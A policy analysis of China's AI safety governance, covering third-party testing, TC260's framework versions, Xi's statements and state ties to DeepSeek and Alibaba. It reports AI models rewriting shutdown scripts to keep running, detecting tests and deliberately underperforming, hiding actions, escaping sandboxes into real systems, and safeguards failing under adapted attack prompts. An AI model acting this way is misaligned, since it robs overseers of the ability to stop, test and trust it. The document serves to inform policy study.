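Concordia AI, an independent organization in Beijing, tests AI models, does consulting, and publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter. The public depends on outside testers like it because Chinese companies disclose little. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found that the developers had published safety results for 31 of them, and had done so at or before launch for only nine, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately.

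In late 2025 Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 developers in China and abroad using established benchmarks for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Some benchmarks measure what a model can do, such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol or breaking into a practice system. Others measure how safely it behaves, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or whether it answers honestly. The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score, and uses a risk index to identify models with high capability scores and safety scores that are too low.

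The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest risk index had risen over the previous year by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry. The DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models had become riskier and then safer again in every area except loss of control. Models that reason step by step were far more capable than others but about equally safe, so they made up most of the riskiest models.

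Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August, a few weeks after launching a second version of its platform, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold, as AI Safety in China reported. Some of that jump may come from changes to the platform. The platform's thresholds have no legal effect in China or anywhere else.

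A test of one model came closer to what an official evaluator would do. On its own initiative, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on November 26, and paid a fee that was agreed in advance and didn't depend on the outcome. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek couldn't change or veto the findings. The testers could send the model requests through its API but couldn't examine its internal workings.

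They found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in every area. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On some biology tests it beat the human baseline. Its safeguards were better than its predecessor's but still fragile. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around them, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails recovered some of the loss, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

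The model rewrote shutdown scripts in a way that would have kept it running in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Concordia AI warns that the model often showed signs of recognizing this kind of test as a test, so the percentages may not reflect how it would behave in real use. In October, a Chinese AI safety group had also reported that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

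DeepSeek deserves credit for paying for a test and letting the results come out. This shows that a leading Chinese developer can tolerate an unflattering outside report, at least when its model is also found to be less dangerous than its rivals' models. It is unclear whether DeepSeek would hire the same testers for a model it expected to fail. No Chinese rule specifies what should happen when a model resists shutdown in 40 percent or even 90 percent of cases.

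### Expertise without authority

Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. Its analysis, written before the DeepSeek test, lists what a government needs to deal with frontier AI: the ability to test models, authority over national security, awareness of industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and access to top leaders. In China these are scattered across the CAC, several ministries, the security services and the technical institutes, so Beijing has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risk.

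CAISI has little more formal power, but it has better access to models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, and Asia Society sees no Chinese equivalent to the close working relationship between CAISI's testers and the labs. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has also tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The setting matters because testers need to know nuclear secrets to judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon. China's technical institutes don't appear to have comparable ties to the police and security bodies that could let them test models under classified conditions.

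Triolo is more optimistic about China's scattered arrangement. He thinks foreigners who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was may have had the wrong question, since Beijing also governs semiconductors and biotechnology through overlapping institutions. In his account, the Shanghai laboratory builds the testing infrastructure, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks deserve testing. This is a fair defense of how China researches AI safety, and having several testers makes it less likely that a danger will be missed. But halting a developer requires someone with the responsibility to declare that a model has failed. If no tester has that role, the developer can cite whichever report suits it. Triolo himself says China still has to combine these strengths into a trusted national evaluator.

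Some Chinese scholars want to close the gap by law. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have proposed a permanent center that would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators to assess the risks of open-source models. In an essay that AI Safety in China described in late 2025, Zhou Hui, who led the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' draft AI law, proposes giving the State Council explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies under strict conditions. Giving this power to the cabinet rather than to an evaluator is probably realistic, since a decision to stop DeepSeek would go to China's top leaders in any case.

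### When a stronger body adopts the finding

An evaluator that can't give orders can still influence a developer by convincing an agency that can. The CAC could refuse a filing based on a finding by CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Ministry of Public Security, which enforces network security rules for companies, could send inspectors. The Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, could frighten a company without citing any rule.

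Because Xi's chief of staff sits above the CAC, Asia Society expects threat assessments that come through the CAC and related security channels to move quickly toward the top leadership. A CAICT finding would move more slowly if it had to go through MIIT. But TC260's working group includes people from CAICT, CNCERT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a police research institute, so a worried tester would have contacts at the other organizations.

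The OpenClaw episode shows how this can work. On February 5, 2026, a vulnerability database under MIIT warned that some versions of the program carried relatively high security risks. CNCERT issued its own warning in mid-March. AI Safety in China's timeline shows that the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, published a guide to using OpenClaw safely about a week later, some six weeks after the first warning. Discussion of the guide drew more than a million views on one social network. TC260 then drafted a practice guide, and the industry alliance began testing the cloud platforms that host the program.

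This is evidence that powerful Chinese bodies act on technical findings about AI, but much weaker evidence that they would halt a favored developer. The agencies told people to be careful with OpenClaw but did not ban it, and it wasn't the flagship of a Chinese company that the leadership was counting on. Six weeks is also far longer than the ten days an evaluator would have had with Kimi K3.

The stronger body also has to care about the same danger. Graylin's contacts at the 2026 conference told him that regulators still understood safety mainly as control of information and paid little attention to loss of control over AI. A CAC official with that outlook might act within hours on a model that insults Xi but give low priority to a report about shutdown scripts.

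A security service might take a report of dangerous hacking ability very seriously and still not want the work to stop, because a model that is exceptionally good at cyberattacks could be useful to it. The same could be true of the armed forces, which, according to Asia Society, have teams that look for commercial breakthroughs with military uses. Both would have good reason to keep the model's weights off the internet and out of foreign hands, but much less reason to halt its training or its use inside China.

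## What Chinese authorities say about dangerous and uncontrollable AI

A CAC official who reads that a model rewrites shutdown scripts is more likely to act if the leadership has said that such behavior matters. Since 2024, the leadership has said so more and more plainly. The most detailed statements come from TC260, a standards committee under CAC guidance, which has issued three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework. Xi has also said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control. Neither the Framework nor Xi's speeches give an evaluator the power to halt a model. But Chinese officials have turned parts of the Framework into standards, and its later versions describe some of the dangers that worry Amodei.

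### Three versions of the Framework

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 9, 2024 | September 15, 2025 | September 14, 2026 |
| Issuer | TC260 | TC260 and CNCERT | TC260 |
| Legal force | None | None | None |
| Loss of control | A future possibility | A future possibility that could begin with a sudden leap in intelligence | Partly present already, in models that resist shutdown and deceive testers |
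| Main additions | First list of risks and countermeasures | Risk grades, weapons knowledge, open-source models | AI agents, robots, self-improving AI |

TC260 wrote the first version of the framework to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of diplomatic principles, and to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers, according to the introduction in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens that version to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

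The second version was more practical, and more organizations helped write it. Its acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei, alongside research laboratories, universities and technical institutes close to the government, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). Both the main regulator, the CAC, and the industry it regulates helped describe the dangers in the third version. TC260 brought in the CAC's data and technology center and the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, as well as companies and research institutes, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement on the Xinhua news agency's website.

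A company that ignores the Framework does not break the law. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products. In a fuller Chinese text of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he compares it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. Developers have a reason to follow the Framework because they need the CAC's approval to launch public services.

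Version 1.0 treated loss of control as a distant scenario. It said it could not rule out a future AI that would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, The Straits Times reported. The version released a year later described how this might begin, with a sudden leap in intelligence larger than anyone expected, and added a governance principle on preventing loss of control. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called this change a "major leap". He said the aim was to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily.

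Version 2.0 also warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and told developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. It was vaguer about open-weight models. It acknowledged that they make it easier for criminals to train malicious models, but its remedy was to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from one model to others built on it. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, and they seem right, because a criminal who retrains a model to help with fraud isn't exploiting an inherited flaw.

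### What version 3.0 adds

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a box of industry reports on incidents of unintended model behavior. Some models did not comply with shutdown orders and disabled or rewrote the shutdown script to continue their task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favorable result. Some broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores.

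TC260 doesn't name the models, but the break-ins may include one in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Chinese models have escaped from tests too. The Straits Times reported that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute.

TC260 classes all this as a risk that comes from the model itself, separate from the risk that people will misuse it. It says such behavior makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust. Unreliable tests weaken any plan in which a failed test triggers a halt, because a model that recognizes the test might pass it. TC260 had already described as a danger the behavior that Concordia AI found in DeepSeek V4 Pro two months later, but this description didn't oblige DeepSeek to address it.

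Version 3.0's preface also says that AI is starting to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which models help produce better models, which can then do the same. It says people should be alert to whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control. AI Safety in China reported that Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned about the same danger at that July's World AI Conference. So at least one person with access to the top leaders was making this argument more than a year before TC260 adopted it.

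Another new passage concerns cyberattacks that no human planned. An agent with a legitimate task might decide that breaking into a system is the best way to finish it, and carry out the attack on its own. TC260 says severe cases could cause widespread damage without warning. Making chatbots better at refusing criminals' requests for malware would do little to prevent such attacks.

The drafters are less specific about what to do. On catastrophic risks, they call for active research into guidelines that everyone could agree on, which falls far short of a rule that stops a model. The same paragraph makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority", although it also describes preventing risks as the overall starting point and goal. A regulator who wanted to halt a model and the developer who opposed the halt could each quote part of the same sentence in support.

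TC260 is now franker about open-weight models. It acknowledges that users can remove or weaken their safeguards and that nobody can push a fix to every copy. Wen's interviewer said the new version also draws red lines by prohibiting certain conduct when people download and use open models. As described, those red lines restrict users but wouldn't stop a developer from publishing the weights.

### How the risk grades work

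Version 2.0 introduced a system for grading risks, and version 3.0 keeps it. The grade depends mainly on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Regulators and companies are supposed to match their precautions to the grade.

Suppose an electricity company builds an agent on a DeepSeek model to manage grid repairs, where a mistake could black out a city. If the agent only drafts a repair schedule for an engineer to approve, its level of intelligence matters less than if it plans the work and switches equipment off by itself. A version that covers one county is a smaller risk than one that covers several provinces. The autonomous version in several provinces would presumably get a high risk grade and need the strictest precautions. The company could lower the grade without changing DeepSeek's model, either by giving the engineer the final decision or by limiting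 the agent to one county.

This is a reasonable way to regulate the uses of AI, but it works poorly for a dangerous model that never leaves its developer. If 50 engineers at DeepSeek use a private model to write code, the setting is ordinary office work and the scale is tiny, even if the model could also carry out serious cyberattacks. Only the model's level of intelligence would raise the grade. The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI avoids this problem because its red zone depends on dangerous abilities.

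Someone also has to assign the grade, and Sheehan and Singer report that version 2.0's drafters wanted each sector's regulators to adapt the system to their own fields. An energy regulator could do that for the grid. But a general-purpose model that can help design a pathogen doesn't belong to any one sector before someone uses it, and the sector regulators might each assume it is another agency's problem.

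The Framework has no legal force, so no grade can halt a developer by itself. A regulator would have to write the grades into a binding rule or cite them when using a power it already has. A sentence in the principles of version 3.0 calls for timely measures against risks to national security or human survival, but it doesn't name the measures or the body that would take them.

In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies says the new system combines companies' own assessments, verification by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. This leaves room for an outside evaluator, but Li doesn't explain what would happen if the evaluator and the company disagreed. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology center, says in the same report that China still lacks regular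 professional tests for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for how well safety guardrails work.

The same report says companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to retirement, and should be able to find and deal with problems. Version 2.0 had already recommended "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and said humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. A circuit breaker stops a running system, but someone has to decide when to use it. If that person works for the developer, the circuit breaker gives the state no extra power over the company. A circuit breaker may also fail if the model disables shutdown scripts.

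A formal standard could make the grades much more important. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft one on classifying and grading AI risks. If the CAC made compliance with that standard a condition of filing, a high enough grade could block a release. The Framework's current grades are too general to use this way, and Sheehan and Singer describe them as high-level and a bit bureaucratic.

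### Emergencies

TC260 also published guidelines for AI security incidents on September 22, 2025, a week after version 2.0. They cover three types of incident and give companies a framework for classifying, grading and responding to them. As AI Safety in China points out, the guidelines don't explicitly address the dangers of the most advanced models, but they do set up basic systems and lines of communication that officials could later use in a catastrophe.

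These guidelines don't serve as a danger threshold. An emergency response normally begins after an incident, such as a data leak, whereas an advance threshold is meant to trigger action earlier, for example when an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can design a pathogen. The guidelines also leave suspension to the company. That makes sense for a data leak, because the company can act fastest and usually wants the leak to stop, but a developer about to launch its best model has much less reason to suspend the launch.

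The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-run organization close to the CAC, has proposed something closer to a real halt. In a report on AI governance, it suggested international emergency protocols that countries could activate once they identify a catastrophic risk, with measures that would include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. It also suggested shared testing tools for early warning across borders, and joint limits on using AI in work related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. According to AI Safety in China, the report could influence the CAC.

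That proposal would let officials act on a risk before anyone is hurt, and it covers experiments as well as products. But it is about international cooperation, so Beijing could support such a protocol at the UN for years without giving any Chinese agency the same power over DeepSeek.

### What Xi and the Politburo have said

The Politburo, made up of the Party's top leaders, held a study session on AI in April 2025. At these sessions, an expert briefs the leaders and Xi then sets out the Party's line. Zheng Nanning gave the briefing on AI, and Xi called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

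Xi went further in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI was advancing at a "staggering speed" and said governments must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI, so it has a reason to collect encouraging quotations, but this one is clear enough. Xi also said AI should always remain under human control, and he asked for laws and regulations as well as monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

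Two months later, almost the same list appeared in version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control. The principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, in the same order, and ends with the same demand for human control. The similarity is good evidence that Xi's words reach the people who write technical guidance. It also gives officials some protection, because someone at the CAC who wants to stop a model that resists shutdown can now say he is carrying out the general secretary's instructions.

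The slogan doesn't settle the matter for him, however, because MIIT could answer that the developer's guardrails already keep the model under human control. The slogan also doesn't define how much risk is too much or whether to slow down. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi repeated it during his September 2026 visit to the White House, where Trump was resisting curbs on AI. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow anything down.

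A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but that the government was still undecided about it. Xi's July speech and version 3.0 came later and make the concern look firmer, but they don't show what the leadership would give up for AI safety.

### One word for safety and security

Part of the uncertainty comes from the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". It appears twice on the cover of version 3.0, officially translated as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in TC260's name. It is also in the name of the Ministry of State Security and in "content safety", the usual term for keeping prohibited material out of an online service.

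Chinese officials who write about "AI safety" may mean leaked data or insults to the Party rather than the rogue models an American reader of the translation might think of. The Framework covers all of these. Its third version lists models that refuse to shut down, models that make things up, and attackers who trick a model into producing illegal information. It also lists the danger that "individual countries," an obvious reference to the United States, will use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software.

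That last item shows how an official could cite *anquan* against a halt. If dependence on American chips is a security risk, then a stronger Chinese AI industry makes the country more secure, and halting its best developer makes it less secure. The official could then present both sides of the decision as a matter of *anquan*, without having to choose development over safety.

On September 13, 2026, the day before version 3.0 came out, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, and he called for comprehensively stronger AI security, The Straits Times reported. A Chinese model equally good at finding software flaws would help with defense, which gives his ministry another reason not to want such a model stopped.

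### Rules in preparation, or mostly censorship?

Some of the evidence suggests that China is preparing binding rules on dangerous AI. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 produced a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards were in effect by the time of version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards and regulations much faster than the United States would. In May 2026, more than 350 people from over 200 organizations met in Shanghai to discuss 16 proposed national standards on AI safety, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that in early September China's AI regulator flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

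The Framework also seems to be meant for people inside China, although TC260 publishes an official English text. If it were mainly diplomacy, foreigners could learn little from it about what Chinese regulators intend to do at home. All three versions appeared during China's annual cybersecurity week in September, so the release of version 3.0 ten days before Xi met Trump was probably a coincidence. Sheehan and Singer make a similar argument about version 2.0, which came out at this domestic event even though the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week.

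The evidence on the other side is mostly about what regulators have enforced. The first standards from version 1.0 to take effect covered the labeling of AI-generated content, which helps the state control information at least as much as it protects people from dangerous models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, covered current harms but not the emerging risks of frontier models. The filing test still mostly checks content. CAICT has rated loss of control to a future general AI only a "medium-low" priority.

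Chinese companies pay attention to what the state checks. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* finds that people in the industry concentrate on practical matters such as chip restrictions, model filings, content compliance and copyright. This makes sense because a developer can lose its app over prohibited content, while no Chinese rule sets a comparable penalty for building a model that deceives its testers.

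The second reading is right about enforcement up to now, but less convincing about what officials believe. If *anquan* meant only censorship, TC260 would not have needed to write about models that hide their abilities, and Xi, in Shanghai, would not have needed to mention loss of control. As Sheehan and Singer point out, a ruling party that wants to control everything also has its own reasons to fear AI that escapes human control, since that AI would escape the Party's control too.

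The next standards should show which concern is taking priority. AI Safety in China suggested watching for an updated plan from TC260's AI safety working group. Binding tests for dangerous abilities in that plan would be strong evidence for the first reading, while more standards on labels and data would favor the second. Even if a strict test were adopted, the leadership might put other priorities ahead of it. Sheehan and Singer found in late 2025 that Beijing was giving more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both practice and public statements.

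## Favored developers and the drive for technological self-reliance

Beijing's hopes for AI rest on a small number of companies. A regulator who stopped one of them would damage a company the state has spent years helping to build, and the more the state favors a company, the harder it would be to stop.

A favored developer is one whose success the Chinese state treats as a national goal and supports with money, access or protection. Outsiders have to infer which companies are favored, because officials don't publish a list. State funds may own shares in the company, or the government may give it subsidies or scarce computing power. Its founder may meet national leaders. National plans may depend on its products, and Chinese diplomats may defend it abroad.

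### Which signs mean something

State investment is a weak sign that a developer is favored because it is so common. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese governments set up an average of 238 new venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018. People at the 2026 World AI Conference told Graylin and colleagues that central and local governments still want shares in start-ups, and that firms that want to expand abroad often resist because a state shareholder can hurt them there.

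Cities also offer office space, some computing power and meetings with local leaders, which companies often value most. They support many companies this way because the Party judges regional leaders partly on jobs, tax revenue and innovation. A subsidy from Hangzhou shows that the city wants the company to succeed, but Xi may still not protect it from the CAC.

Defending a developer diplomatically takes Beijing little effort too. In July 2026, senior US officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, or training new models on their outputs. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the main example. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) flatly rejected the charge and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center.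 MOFCOM called the threat of sanctions a form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In September it accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly", as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported. MOFCOM would probably have defended any Chinese AI company that Washington accused. But MOFCOM would also have to refuse an export license if Beijing wanted to keep Kimi's weights in China, and restricting a company it had just defended would look a little awkward.

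Access to national leaders and a place in national plans are rarer. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the leadership began inviting AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings after DeepSeek's R1 came out. At the best known of these, in February 2025, Xi met the heads of leading private companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, both attended.

### How much of DeepSeek the state owns

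Graylin correctly describes DeepSeek as "partially state-owned", but the state's stake is small and carries almost no votes. DeepSeek raised about RMB 51 billion in June 2026 and another RMB 105.5 billion in the autumn. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists the shareholders the company registered on November 17.

| Registered shareholder | Share of DeepSeek | Who is behind it |
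|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.7% | Mostly Liang, through a partnership older than the 2026 funding |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.6% | Liang himself |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | 17.3% | Investors in the second round |
| Hangzhou Chengli | 7.0% | Investors in the first round |
| National AI industry investment fund | 0.4% | The state |

The national fund's direct stake was even smaller after the first round, at about 0.28 percent, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Most of the state's money came in the second round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined. According to a summary of that report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, state investors supplied 27 percent of the second round, compared with 2 percent of the first. The second-round investors together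 own 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, so the state's total share is roughly 5 percent.

Liang still controls the company. He holds about 67.4 percent directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), and he owns 99 percent of the firm that manages the second-round investors' partnership. 郭's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026) reports that the second-round investors have no votes and that, among the first-round investors, only the national fund does.

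DeepSeek could largely dictate these terms. Some state investors stayed out because their own rules didn't let them invest through such a structure (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*). Others asked for better terms and learned they couldn't negotiate. Investors also received little information about the company. So China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator that invested in the second round, can't vote to stop a training run and might not know that one is under way.

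The shares matter more as a reason not to halt DeepSeek. State investors put about RMB 28 billion into the second round, which valued the company at $91.7 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The two largest outside investors were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. An official who blocked DeepSeek's next release would reduce the value of shares that many of China's biggest companies now own, and several of those companies also have access to the leadership.

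DeepSeek's plans to go public could give the state more influence over the company. 郭 reports that DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies. The listing would need regulators' approval, and Ant Group's experience shows how late they can withdraw that approval. Until the shares start trading, Liang would find it hard to refuse a quiet request to postpone a model.

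DeepSeek's strongest claim to favor is its reputation as a national champion. Graylin finds that DeepSeek has no conventional business model and that its valuation rests partly on investors expecting the state to underwrite its long-term success. If the investors are right, Beijing has an informal commitment to DeepSeek worth far more than its shares.

### Alibaba and a less favored firm

Alibaba shows that a company can regain Beijing's favor. The government punished it heavily in 2020 and 2021, and its co-founder Jack Ma largely disappeared from public life. Alibaba is a private company listed in New York and Hong Kong, and the state doesn't have a controlling stake. In January 2023, the Financial Times reported that a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary. Such stakes can come with a board seat. One director at an important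 subsidiary could give the state more influence than China Mobile gets from its much larger investment in DeepSeek.

Alibaba's value to the state now comes mainly from its technology. Developers around the world build on its open-weight Qwen models, its cloud business rents computing power to other Chinese companies, and its T-Head unit designs AI chips. In September 2025, state television showed a China Unicom data center that used T-Head chips. The coverage suggests that Beijing sees Alibaba, a private company, as part of the answer to American export controls.

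Alibaba also has other businesses, so if the CAC delayed a Qwen model by three months, it would still have income from its online stores and cloud customers. DeepSeek has little besides its models, so the same delay would hurt it more and would be more embarrassing for its backers. But Alibaba's size gives the state many more ways to pressure it.

Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and later became part of the American company Meta. After the two companies split, Manus raised more than $500 million, and it is now reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Manus built its product on other companies' models and doesn't make chips, so, unlike DeepSeek, it hardly matters to China's plans for self-reliance. Beijing could halt Manus's service with little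 strategic harm, so doing that over a safety risk would be only weak evidence of how it would treat DeepSeek.

### Self-reliance as policy

Self-reliance is the Party's goal of freeing China from dependence on foreign technology, above all advanced chips. American sanctions on the telecom equipment maker ZTE in 2018 made this goal more urgent. Within weeks, Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for", as Kristy Loke notes in the collection by Graylin and colleagues.

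Two current policies turn the goal into targets. The State Council's AI Plus program, announced in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government, with AI agents and smart devices reaching more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, published two months later, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other core technologies.

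AI Plus creates customers for Chinese models, and the five-year plan is supposed to supply the chips to run them. Both mean a halt would do more damage. If hospitals and power companies build their systems on a DeepSeek model, suspending DeepSeek's service would disrupt them too, although those that had downloaded the weights could keep running their own copies.

Chips are the weak point in China's drive for self-reliance. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one described them as "less than H100", an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei tries to compensate by linking up to 8,192 of its newer chips into a single system. But engineers still have to adapt their models to the domestic hardware, and developers of the most advanced models mostly train on Nvidia chips accessed through partners abroad.

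### Two times self-reliance hurt the favored firms

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing for technical reasons. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but the company still couldn't complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, the work of running a finished model. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that these failures were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned launch in May.

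The second case was an outright order. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them and had already started testing, but then told their suppliers to stop work. Officials had earlier discouraged purchases of another Nvidia chip, the H20, and the CAC had summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible backdoors in it.

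These cases suggest that Beijing might let a favored developer fall behind. It pushed DeepSeek toward worse chips at the height of the company's fame, and it stopped Alibaba from buying hardware the company wanted. The CAC, the regulator most likely to halt a model's release, issued the order on Nvidia chips and delivered it to the companies privately.

However, officials made these sacrifices for self-reliance, the main reason they favor these companies. They could justify losing a few months by saying it would make Chinese AI stronger, but that justification doesn't apply to a halt over a dangerous model. The DeepSeek case also shows officials giving way. When the Huawei chips failed, the company returned to Nvidia, and nobody seems to have punished it. The campaign didn't end demand for Nvidia hardware either. 智东西 reports that rising prices for Nvidia's B300 chips were one reason DeepSeek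 doubled its second funding round.

### Where safety and self-reliance meet

Safety and self-reliance compete most directly for computing power. Thorough testing of a large model uses scarce chips that could be training the next one. Engineers who adapt models to Huawei's hardware also have less time for safety work. Several people at Chinese labs told Graylin that labs short of resources were more likely to test less thoroughly, and argued that Washington would loosen its chip controls if it really cared about safety. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and a lab with more chips might not use them for testing, but it is plausible that labs short of resources are more likely to test less thoroughly.

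An official who wants to protect DeepSeek from a halt could also argue, without appearing to dismiss safety, that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The phrase is common in Party circles. The Carnegie Endowment quotes it as the title of an article by Zhang Linghan, the law scholar who has pointed out how little testing Chinese rules require.

In other cases, the same measure can serve both security and self-reliance. A foreign chip with a hidden backdoor would be both a security risk and a form of dependence, so the CAC could question Nvidia on either ground. Keeping the weights of a dangerous model in China would limit its misuse abroad and deny the technology to rivals. A halt on transfer abroad therefore fits self-reliance better than the other possible halts. It would still have a financial cost, since Graylin finds that Chinese labs earn a growing share of their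 revenue abroad.

A halt to training is much harder to reconcile with self-reliance. Perhaps the best argument for a halt is that an uncontrollable model is useless to a government that wants to rely on it. A power company can't depend on an agent that ignores shutdown orders. But that is a reason to fix the model before selling it, and DeepSeek's engineers would say they need to keep training to fix it.

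### The State Council asks for speed and testing

On June 29, 2026, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that considered AI along with foreign trade, carbon emissions and health. Xinhua's official English account, *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), is mostly about speeding up development. The meeting called for quicker breakthroughs in key technologies, "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", more talent and funding, and faster commercial use of AI products. It also told officials to uphold "the bottom line of AI security".

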